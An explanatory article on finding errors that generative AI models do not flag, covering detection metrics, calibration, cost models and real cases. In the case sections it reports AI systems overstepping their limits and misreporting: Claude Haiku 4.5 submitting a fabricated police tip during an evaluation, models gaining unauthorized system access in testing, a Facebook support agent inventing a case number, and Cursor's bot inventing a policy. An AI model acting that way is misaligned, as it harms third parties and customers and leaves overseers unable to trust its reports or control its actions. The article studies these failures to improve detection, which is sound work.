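# Detecting errors in generative AI outputs when the model does not flag them

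## Errors, flags and how detection is measured

Generative AI models produce text, images, code and other material in response to a request. Some of their outputs are wrong, and wrong outputs usually have the same form and assured tone as correct ones. Error detection means finding the wrong outputs before anyone acts on them. It relies on signals from the model, on other software and on people. It also needs its own measures, because a model's accuracy score does not measure how many of its mistakes anyone would notice.

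### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training, in which developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. At this stage, the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from, with no statement labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains.

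This training removes some mistakes and leaves others. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong. A person's birthday follows no pattern, and if the date was rare or absent in the training text, the model still assigns probabilities to dates and the software still prints one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. One was "03-07", which looks no different from a correct answer. Later stages of training could teach a model to decline to answer in such cases, but in practice they often reward a confident guess.

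A plausible falsehood of this sort is commonly called a hallucination. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to false content that a system presents with confidence, and also to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST adds that systems can also invent supporting material, including citations and the steps of an argument. A convincing justification is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

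"Error" is a wider term than either. It includes an incorrect sum, a symptom missing from a clinical note, or a refund calculated under last year's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists failures of basic reasoning, failures on unfamiliar inputs and failures in using tools alongside hallucination. For detection, an error is any output that is wrong when compared with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the model.

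### Flagged, caught or missed

A flag is any signal that an output may be wrong. The model can flag its own output by declining to answer or reporting low confidence. If it does not, another check or a person may still catch the mistake. An undetected error is one that none of these catches before someone acts on it. Handling a flagged error typically takes a repeated question or a few minutes of someone's attention, while the consequences of an undetected error depend on what someone does because of it.

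*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that turn a customer's pizza order into a structured order for other software to process. Each order has exactly one of four outcomes: the structured order is correct, it is well-formed but wrong (a silent error), it is too malformed for the software to read, or the model refuses the request. The software can ask the customer again after a malformed order or a refusal, but after a silent error it sends the wrong order to the kitchen.

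The same split appears when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task through software. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) studies agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. It counts a failure as silent when the code produces a valid part that displays properly, the agent reports the job done, and measurement shows that the part fails at least one requirement. A crash does not count because everyone can see it. In the paper's example, a part looks fine on screen but its bolt holes lie on a circle of the wrong diameter, and the agent states a confidence of 0.97.

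Both definitions cover only what happens up to the delivery of the output. An engineer who measures the part before sending it to the workshop can still catch a silent failure. A flagged error can also go undetected if the person who receives the flag approves the output without checking it. The number of silent errors shows how much is left for later checks to catch, but how many errors ultimately go undetected also depends on those checks.

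### What it takes to see an error

Some errors are visible in the output itself. In the pizza study's setting, one customer asked for "a pizza with cheese, wait no cheese, only tomato sauce", and an earlier model turned this into an order with both cheese and no cheese. The order is clearly wrong even to someone who didn't hear the customer, and a simple program that looks for contradictory toppings would find the error.

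Other errors can be found only by comparing the output with a source or record. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that the customer could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The advice was clear and plausible, so a reader could detect the error only by checking the airline's actual policy.

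Sometimes a reader needs expert knowledge to detect an error. A research paper introducing Google's medical model Med-Gemini included, in a section on head scans, an output in which the model mentioned the "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists. The term combines the names of the basal ganglia, a group of regions deep in the brain, and the basilar artery. To a layperson it looks like any other anatomical term. According to The Verge, nobody at Google noticed the error in the paper or the accompanying blog post, and a neurologist, Bryan Moore, pointed it out.

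The hardest errors to find show up only through their consequences. Suppose a model reads a faint shadow on a scan as harmless, and a radiologist agrees. If the shadow is an early tumour, the error may not be apparent until a later scan. No review at the time could have settled the question, because the evidence did not exist yet. Testing before release can also miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use.

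These categories sort errors by the minimum needed to reveal them, which can differ from how they were actually found. The customer could have checked the chatbot's bereavement advice immediately, but learned it was wrong only later, from the airline's employees. An error's category also depends on the materials available. A false statement in a summary is easy to find with the original document at hand and much harder to find if that document is lost.

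Researchers distinguish, with some overlap, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material given to the model, and extrinsic ones, which add claims the material does not contain. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, software can often detect the contradiction by comparing the two texts. Plausible additions are harder to detect, as *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) observes, because checking them often requires knowledge from outside the document.

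In everyday use, people easily catch obvious errors but miss convincing ones, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out. Users who judge a model by experience count only the errors they noticed, so they can greatly underestimate how often it errs, and their sample of errors is skewed towards obvious ones.

### The two-by-two table

Measuring a check requires comparing its flags with the ground truth. Each output is either wrong or right, and the check either flags it or does not, so there are four possible results. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a check might flag 30 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 right ones.

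| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Wrong** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Right** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, and the check has no effect on it. Three further measures describe what the check does:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it wrongly flags: 95 / 950 = 10%.
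- The residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and have passed every check. With this one check it is 20 / 1,000 = 2%.

The residual error rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses, here 5% × 40% = 2%. This assumes that people stop every flagged error. If a reviewer mistakenly clears 5 of the 30 real errors among the 125 flagged outputs, those 5 get through along with the 20 that the check missed, and the residual error rate rises to 2.5%.

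The formula also shows how the error rate alone can mislead. Suppose a second model errs on only 3% of outputs, but its errors are so plausible that the check finds just 10% of them. Out of 1,000 outputs, 30 are wrong, the check catches 3, and 27 get through. With the first model, 50 were wrong and 20 got through. If each missed error does the same damage, the second model is worse to rely on, even though it makes fewer errors.

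The detection rate is the share of errors that the check flags. It is often mistaken for the chance that a flag is correct, which is the share of flags that point to a real error. In the table, the check catches 60% of errors, but only 30 of its 125 flags (24%) point to a real error. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The imbalance grows as the model improves. At an error rate of 1%, the same check would flag 6 of 10 wrong outputs and 99 of 990 right ones, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct. The residual error rate would fall to 0.4%, but a reviewer would go through more than sixteen false alarms for every real error found.

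In daily operation, most of this table is blank. A team that investigates its flags learns that 30 caught real errors and 95 were false alarms, but not that the other 875 outputs divide into 855 right and 20 wrong, because nothing prompted anyone to check them. The team can't calculate the detection rate or the residual error rate without ground truth for these unflagged outputs.

### Scores, calibration and discrimination

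Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no. The score can come from the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the probability of the label the model chose by the total probability of all the permitted labels. If "refund" has a probability of 0.6 and "no refund" 0.2, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the confidence in "refund" is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. For longer answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the same way. A model can also state its confidence as a percentage, or the user can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree.

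A score becomes a flag once someone sets a threshold, for instance by sending every output that scores below 80% to a human reviewer. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers, so each threshold produces its own two-by-two table.

A score's usefulness depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

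Four answers, two right and two wrong, are enough to show that a score can have one property and lack the other.

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Right | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | Wrong | 50% | 97% |
| 4 | Wrong | 50% | 96% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 50% and half the answers are right. It is useless for finding the mistakes, though, because all four pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, which makes its AUROC 0.5. Score B is very poorly calibrated, averaging 97.5% when accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because both right answers score above both wrong ones. If answers 2 and 3 swapped scores, three of the four pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would be 0.75.

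The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With all four answers in a single group, score A has an error of zero and score B has an error of 47.5 percentage points, so score A looks better on this measure alone. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) warns that, after rescaling, a model can have a small calibration error simply by being uncertain about everything, and recommends reporting discrimination as well.

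Bad calibration is also the easier fault to fix. With enough answers whose outcomes are known, an engineer can map the scores onto more realistic percentages. As Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a mapping that keeps the answers in the same order does not change the AUROC. No such mapping can therefore make score A useful.

### Abstention and coverage

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Some papers, including *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), instead report selective risk, which is the error rate on those cases when each answer is simply right or wrong.

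What abstention can achieve depends on the score's discrimination. With score B and a threshold of 97.5%, the system answers the first two questions and abstains on the other two, for a coverage of 50% and a selective accuracy of 100%. Score A has no useful threshold, because the system either answers all four questions, at 50% accuracy, or answers none.

If every flagged output among the 1,000 above goes to a person, coverage is 87.5% and selective accuracy is 855 / 875, or about 97.7%. The 20 wrong outputs that remain are 2.3% of the 875 answered cases and 2% of all 1,000 outputs, which is the residual error rate. Selective accuracy means little without coverage, because a system can score highly by answering only the easiest cases and leaving the rest to people.

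## What an undetected error costs in refunds, diagnosis and security

Anyone choosing between two systems, or deciding whether to pay for another check, needs to know how much damage undetected errors do and how much it costs to catch the others. The residual error rate measures neither, but putting a price on each cell of the two-by-two table gives both figures.

### The cost formula

A correct output that nobody flags adds no cost. Each of the other three cells does, so for N outputs:

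Expected cost = N × [e × (1 − d) × U + e × d × C + (1 − e) × f × F]

Here e is the error rate, and d and f are the detection rate and false alarm rate of all the checks together. U is the average cost of an undetected error, for example a refund the company did not owe. C is the average cost of a caught error, and F is the average cost of a false alarm, meaning the time someone spends confirming that a correct output is correct.

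Suppose a company is choosing between two models. Model A makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and the checks catch only 10% of them. Model B makes errors in 6% of its outputs, and the checks catch 90% of them but also raise some false alarms. An undetected error costs $200, a caught error costs $5, and a false alarm costs $2.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 60 |
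| Undetected errors | 18 | 6 |
| Caught errors | 2 | 54 |
| False alarms (0% and 5% of correct outputs) | 0 | 47 |
| Cost of undetected errors | $3,600 | $1,200 |
| Cost of caught errors | $10 | $270 |
| Cost of false alarms | $0 | $94 |
| **Total** | **$3,610** | **$1,564** |

Model B makes three times as many mistakes as model A but costs less than half as much. Almost all of model A's cost comes from its 18 undetected errors.

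The result depends on the $200 cost of an undetected error. If that cost is U dollars instead, model A costs 18U + 10 and model B costs 6U + 364, so model A is cheaper when U is below $29.50. At $10 per undetected error, model A costs $190 and model B costs $424. A shop that uses a model to suggest tags for its product photos may well be in this range, and should pick the model that makes fewer mistakes. Detection matters more than the error rate only when undetected errors are expensive compared with the work of catching them.

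With the original prices, model B keeps its advantage only while the checks catch at least about 73% of its errors. It would keep that advantage even if false alarms cost much more, up to about $45 each. The formula leaves out the cost of running the checks. Model B's lead is $2,046 per 1,000 outputs, or about $2 per output, so paying a reviewer $30 an hour to spend four extra minutes on every output would use up nearly all of it.

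U is usually the hardest of these figures to estimate, partly because an average can depend on rare, very large losses. If 999 out of 1,000 undetected errors cost $30 and the remaining one costs $500,000, the average is about $530. Model A would produce a $500,000 error about once in every 56,000 outputs. A team that tried both models on 10,000 outputs would probably see only $30 errors and conclude that the two models cost about the same. At the true average, model A costs $9,550 per 1,000 outputs and model B costs $3,544.

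### Refunds and prices

An undetected chatbot error cost an Air Canada customer several hundred dollars and took fifteen months to resolve. On November 11, 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for the bereavement rate after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later.

There were several chances to catch the mistake. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the first day to ask about the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after the trip. Moffatt applied on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that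 the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The tribunal made two addition errors in calculating the damages. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. For the outbound flight at the reduced rate, it added C$380, C$62.12 and C$22.11 and got C$474.23 instead of C$464.23. With both sums corrected, the damages would be C$670.88. These errors can be found with a calculator, but Business Law Today repeats the figure of about C$650. Because people's errors also go unnoticed, a fair comparison sets the cost of a model's errors against the cost of the errors people make in the same job.

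Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also denied liability for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

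The tribunal's view on double-checking also makes economic sense. If customers have to verify each answer, even those who received a correct one spend time checking it. The airline can compare the chatbot's answers with its own policy once for everyone.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, although a provincial court can enforce the order. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a generative model wrote the answer. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. The case therefore leaves open whether a clear warning that a chatbot can make mistakes would make the customer responsible for checking its answers.

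C$812 is a small sum for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, so the time to detection can matter more than the cost of a single case. Suppose a chatbot misstates a policy to ten customers a day, at a cost of $200 each. The mistake costs the company $2,000 if it finds the error after one day, and $178,000 if it takes 89 days, the time between Moffatt's chat and the airline's admission.

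#### When support confirms the mistake

Sometimes a customer reports an error and an automated reply persuades them that nothing is wrong. This happened in July 2026 at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. The company told subscribers that prices would go up by "a few dollars", but a typo in one customer's email gave the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls, up from $66 for 48. The actual new price was $69.50 for 48 rolls. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* calculates that the price in the email came to $2.90 a roll, up from $1.38.

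Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that when the customer wrote back to question the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price and apologized for "unclear messaging". Comparing the email with the company's price list, or even with its own announcement of a small increase, would have exposed the typo. The news site SmartCompany made the exchange public. The company said it had "immediately shut down" the agent, and it sent the customer a correction. CXM found no lasting damage, but the company lost its automated support while it reconsidered how to use AI.

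The typo was in the original email, and the agent's job was then to check it. A bad reply at this stage lowers the detection rate of the whole system. Suppose 100 customers receive a wrong price and 60 of them write in. If every reply is correct, 40 errors remain undetected. If the agent confirms the wrong price to 20 of the 60, then 60 errors remain undetected. CXM recommends testing what an agent does when a customer disputes something, since most quality checks test only whether the first answer is right.

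A similar mistake at Cursor, an AI coding tool, hid a fault in the software. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how customers complained in April 2025 that switching devices logged them out. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy, but customers who believed the reply had less reason to keep reporting the problem. Users compared notes on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported canceling their subscriptions. A cofounder apologized and said the company was investigating a bug that caused the logouts.

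The content creator Daniel Fisk Bennett spent days asking a Facebook support agent to pass on a request to change a page name. According to Mitchell, the agent said it was passing the request on and gave him a case number. When he challenged this, the agent said it had made the number up and had not created a ticket. He found out only because he was suspicious. A customer who trusted the number would have kept waiting for a reply.

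#### Errors in the company's favor

In August 2026 the finance company Revolut reduced the number of WeWork offices that some of its paying subscribers could use. It waived its usual early termination fee for customers who wanted to downgrade because of the change. Subscription Insider's *Revolut AI Misfires as Subscribers Try to Downgrade After Plan Change* (2026) cites an exchange, seen by the newspaper City AM, in which Revolut's automated support assistant wrongly told one such customer to expect a £55 fee.

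Revolut does charge a break fee in some circumstances, so the answer was plausible even to someone who knew the normal terms but not the exception. Such errors can happen because a language model has no access to current prices unless someone connects it to a live database, according to a University of Sydney article (2026) about wrong prices from the Australian supermarket Woolworths' assistant. A simple rule check that compared each quoted fee with the current waivers would have caught Revolut's error.

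City AM published its story on August 13, within two weeks of the change. Revolut apologized and said the fee-free option had been temporarily unavailable to some users. The company warns customers that its AI's answers can be wrong or incomplete, and lets them ask for a human agent. But a customer who is told to pay £55 is unlikely to ask for one without a reason to doubt the answer.

Whether an error favors the customer affects the chance that anyone will find it. Air Canada's chatbot promised too much, so the mistake was bound to surface when the customer claimed the money. Revolut's assistant overstated what a customer had to pay. A customer who believed it might have paid, or kept an unwanted plan, without ever learning about the waiver, so complaints undercount errors of this kind.

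Detection also affects who bears the cost. If a customer pays a £55 fee they do not owe and never finds out, the customer loses £55 and the company records it as revenue. A company that includes only its own losses in U will underestimate the value of catching overcharges. Regulators, and customers comparing providers, have reason to count customers' losses as well as the company's.

#### Who covers the loss when an agent handles money

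In the refund cases, the customer could at least dispute the answer, but an agent that moves money can cause a loss before anyone sees the mistake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes an agent that is asked to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, misreads the instructions and loses the money on an unauthorized bet. Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the user. That is not true of AI errors in general, since Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, but his case concerned false information that a company gave its own customer and did not settle who pays when an agent carries out a user's instructions badly.

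Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two startups have proposed the Agentic Risk Standard to fill this gap. For ordinary tasks such as writing a report, a third party would hold the fee until someone has verified the work. For tasks that involve a user's money, the provider would put up collateral, and an insurer could agree to cover losses in exchange for a premium.

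Both arrangements still depend on error detection. If the person verifying a report misses a plausible mistake, the provider gets paid anyway. The insurer has to know how often losses occur. If an agent loses the full $10,000 in one of every 10,000 conversions, a premium of $1 per conversion covers the losses on average. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the premium needs to be $10. An insurer that counts only the failures customers report could set the premium much too low. The researchers expect pricing these risks accurately to be the main bottleneck.

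### Diagnosis

The "basilar ganglia" error in Google's Med-Gemini paper probably harmed no patient, because the output was part of a demonstration. The full phrase was "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died from a lack of blood). The paper came out in May 2024. Its authors or any reader who knew brain anatomy could have noticed the mistake, but according to Futurism, nobody caught it for more than a year.

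Google told the neurologist who reported the error that it was a typo. It later added a note to its blog post saying that the model had learned a common mis-transcription of "basal" from its training data and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. The research paper still contained the error when Futurism covered the story. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the US healthcare provider Providence, took the error more seriously, saying "Two letters, but it's a big deal."

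The error might be harmless in one hospital and delay a patient's care in another, depending on who reads the report next. A neurologist would probably guess that the model meant the basal ganglia. Someone less familiar with the anatomy might think of the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, and look for the wrong problem. A hospital searching its records for patients with damage to the basal ganglia could miss the report.

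Shah also doubted that reviewers would reliably catch such mistakes. The Med-Gemini case gives that doubt some support, because a major company published the paper with the error in it. But the paper's readers were not using the report to treat anyone, and one missed word cannot show how often clinicians miss errors in practice.

#### Missed and false diagnoses

A diagnosis can be wrong because it misses a disease or because it reports one the patient does not have. If a model reports a tumor that does not exist, doctors will normally order another scan or a biopsy before treating it, which gives them a chance to find the error. A missed tumor prompts no such tests, because doctors do not order a biopsy to confirm a normal scan. Missing a disease is therefore often the more harmful error, as well as the harder one to detect.

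The error rate counts a missed cancer and a false cancer diagnosis equally. Suppose two models read 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer, and make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose also that a missed cancer costs $50,000 and a false diagnosis costs $500, because follow-up tests find the mistake before treatment starts.

| Per 10,000 scans | Model C | Model D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed cancers | 5 | 20 |
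| False diagnoses | 200 | 50 |
| Error rate | 2.05% | 0.70% |
| Cost of missed cancers | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of false diagnoses | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| **Total** | **$350,000** | **$1,025,000** |

Model D makes about a third as many errors but costs almost three times as much. Model C is the cheaper choice if a missed cancer costs more than ten times as much as a false diagnosis.

That ratio can be smaller than it looks because false alarms also cause harm. A biopsy can cause complications, and a patient may spend weeks fearing a cancer that isn't there. If follow-up tests don't catch the mistake, the patient may have unnecessary surgery. Some tumors also grow too slowly to ever cause harm, so missing one does little harm and finding it can lead to needless treatment. A hospital should therefore estimate the harm from missed diagnoses and from false alarms separately for each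 disease, instead of using a single U for every error.

The money in the table is also only a stand-in for harm to patients. The hospital pays for extra scans and staff time, but the patient bears most of the harm from a missed disease. As with Revolut's fee, counting only the institution's own spending can favor the wrong system.

Shah argues that AI should have to meet a higher standard than human clinicians. The cost formula gives one reason to agree. A docter who is unsure may say so or ask a colleague, which gives others a chance to catch a mistake. If a model makes the same number of errors but gives no sign of doubt, more of them may get through. Many hospitals may also use the same model and repeat the same mistake. But a model with a much lower error rate could still do less harm overall, even if its remaining errors were harder to find. The relevant comparison is between the total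 harm to patients with and without the model, including harm from the errors that doctors make on their own.

### Security

A model can weaken security by writing insecure code or by missing a flaw in code it reviews. Suppose a model writes a web page where customers can look up their refunds. Customers who follow the link in their email see the right information. But the page doesn't check who is making the request, so anyone who changes the order number in the web address can see a stranger's name and bank details. Ordinary customers have no reason to try this, and a test that opens each order as its owner will pass. If another model reviews the code and reports no problems, the developers have less reason to check it themselves.

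A security engineer or an attacker could find the flaw by trying to open someone else's order. In customer service, an error does damage when a customer happens to run into it. An attacker searches for errors on purpose and can try thousands of order numbers automatically, so even a flaw that no ordinary user would encounter can do damage. Developers have to find every serious flaw because an attacker may need only one.

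Suppose models A and B from the first example are writing code, and model A leaves 18 undetected flaws while model B leaves 6. Each flaw independently has a 10% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, for model A and 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, for model B. Model B leaves a third as many flaws as model A but still has more than half of model A's risk of a break-in.

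If a break-in exposes everything and costs $1 million however the attacker gets in, the expected losses are about $850,000 and $469,000. Adding up the expected cost of each flaw would give $1.8 million for model A, more than the worst possible loss, because it counts the same break-in several times. Adding up costs works when each error does separate damage, as with wrong refunds, but when one error is enough to cause most of the damage, the estimate should use the chance that at least one gets through.

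A high detection rate can give false comfort. The checks on model B catch 90% of its errors, but the company still faces close to an even chance of a break-in. It might do better to spend its money on limiting the damage, for example by storing bank details in a separate system, than on raising the detection rate by a few points.

#### The false police tip

An error can also affect people who never chose to use the model. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

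Claude wrote in its tip, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the website gave no description of the perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. Anyone who compared the tip with the page could have seen that something was wrong, but on its own the tip reads like a cautious message from a real witness.

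According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Most of the delay came from detection, so reporting the tip as soon as it was discovered would have shortened the delay by only nine days.

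The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then searched their records and found it marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had never reached the homicide investigators, so nobody acted on it. But Claude had already acted by submitting the form, and nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time.

The only known consequences were some work for the police and an investigation at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. It ranks them well below the security incidents the company had disclosed earlier. In one set of those incidents, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*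 (2026). The police emphasized what was at stake for victims, grieving families and investigators. Had the tip reached a detective, it could have wasted the detective's time on a real case or drawn suspicion towards an innocent person.

Both assessments can be right, because one concerns the harm that occurred and the other the harm that could have followed. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so there is no good reason to assume the next one would. A sensible estimate of U has to include cases where such a tip reaches the inbox.

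Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

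## Why models do not signal their own mistakes

The easiest way to check a model's output is to ask the model whether the output is correct. This works only if the model has information that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and if its training rewarded it for reporting that information. Often at least one of these conditions is not met.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

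Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For example, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones can't reliably produce true ones.

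To make the comparison exact, they turn the language model into a judge. The judge sees a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They show that, roughly:

Error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The full formula subtracts two usually small corrections. One depends on the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, and the other on how badly calibrated the model is.

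If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of wrong dates, or 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the judge rejects every date, including the true one. Half the statements it evaluates are true, so it is wrong half the time. The model's minimum error rate is twice that 50%, minus the correction of 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess at a birthday is also wrong 364 times out of 365.

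The training text also gives an estimate of how common such gaps are. Alan Turing worked out that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the text probably omits many others. Kalai and colleagues would then expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, though not those that appear many times, such as Einstein's.

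Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, although some researchers conclude that they are. A program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, if developers rewarded it for doing so.

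### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains invented facts.

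Their proposed fix is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 90%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

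This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right should answer, because it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know 700 of the answers on a 1,000-question test. One guesses on the remaining 300 and gets 60 right, while the other abstains.

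| | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 760 | 700 |
| Wrong | 240 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 300 |
| Score with no penalty | 760 | 700 |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 520 | 700 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −1,400 | 700 |

Without a penalty for errors, the model with 240 wrong answers ranks first. A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses.

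The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and the paper also gives the example of India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE. Researchers have used such penalties in tests designed to measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of these tests will not be enough, because developers care most about well-known tests, and that those should penalize wrong answers too. They include SWE-bench, which measures whether models can fix real software bugs.

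A company can use the same reasoning to choose a threshold for its own system. Suppose an undetected error costs $200 and passing a case to a person costs $5. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $200, which is less than $5 only when p is above 97.5%. On a test, the matching penalty for a wrong answer would be 39 points. According to the paper, penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on who uses the model and for what.

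#### How far the argument goes

The argument about test scores combines simple mathematics with a survey of tests. It does not include an experiment comparing a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it, so it does not show how many errors the change would prevent.

There is evidence that models' confidence becomes less reliable after pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points. This fits the claim that later training encourages overconfidence, but other features of that training could also be responsible.

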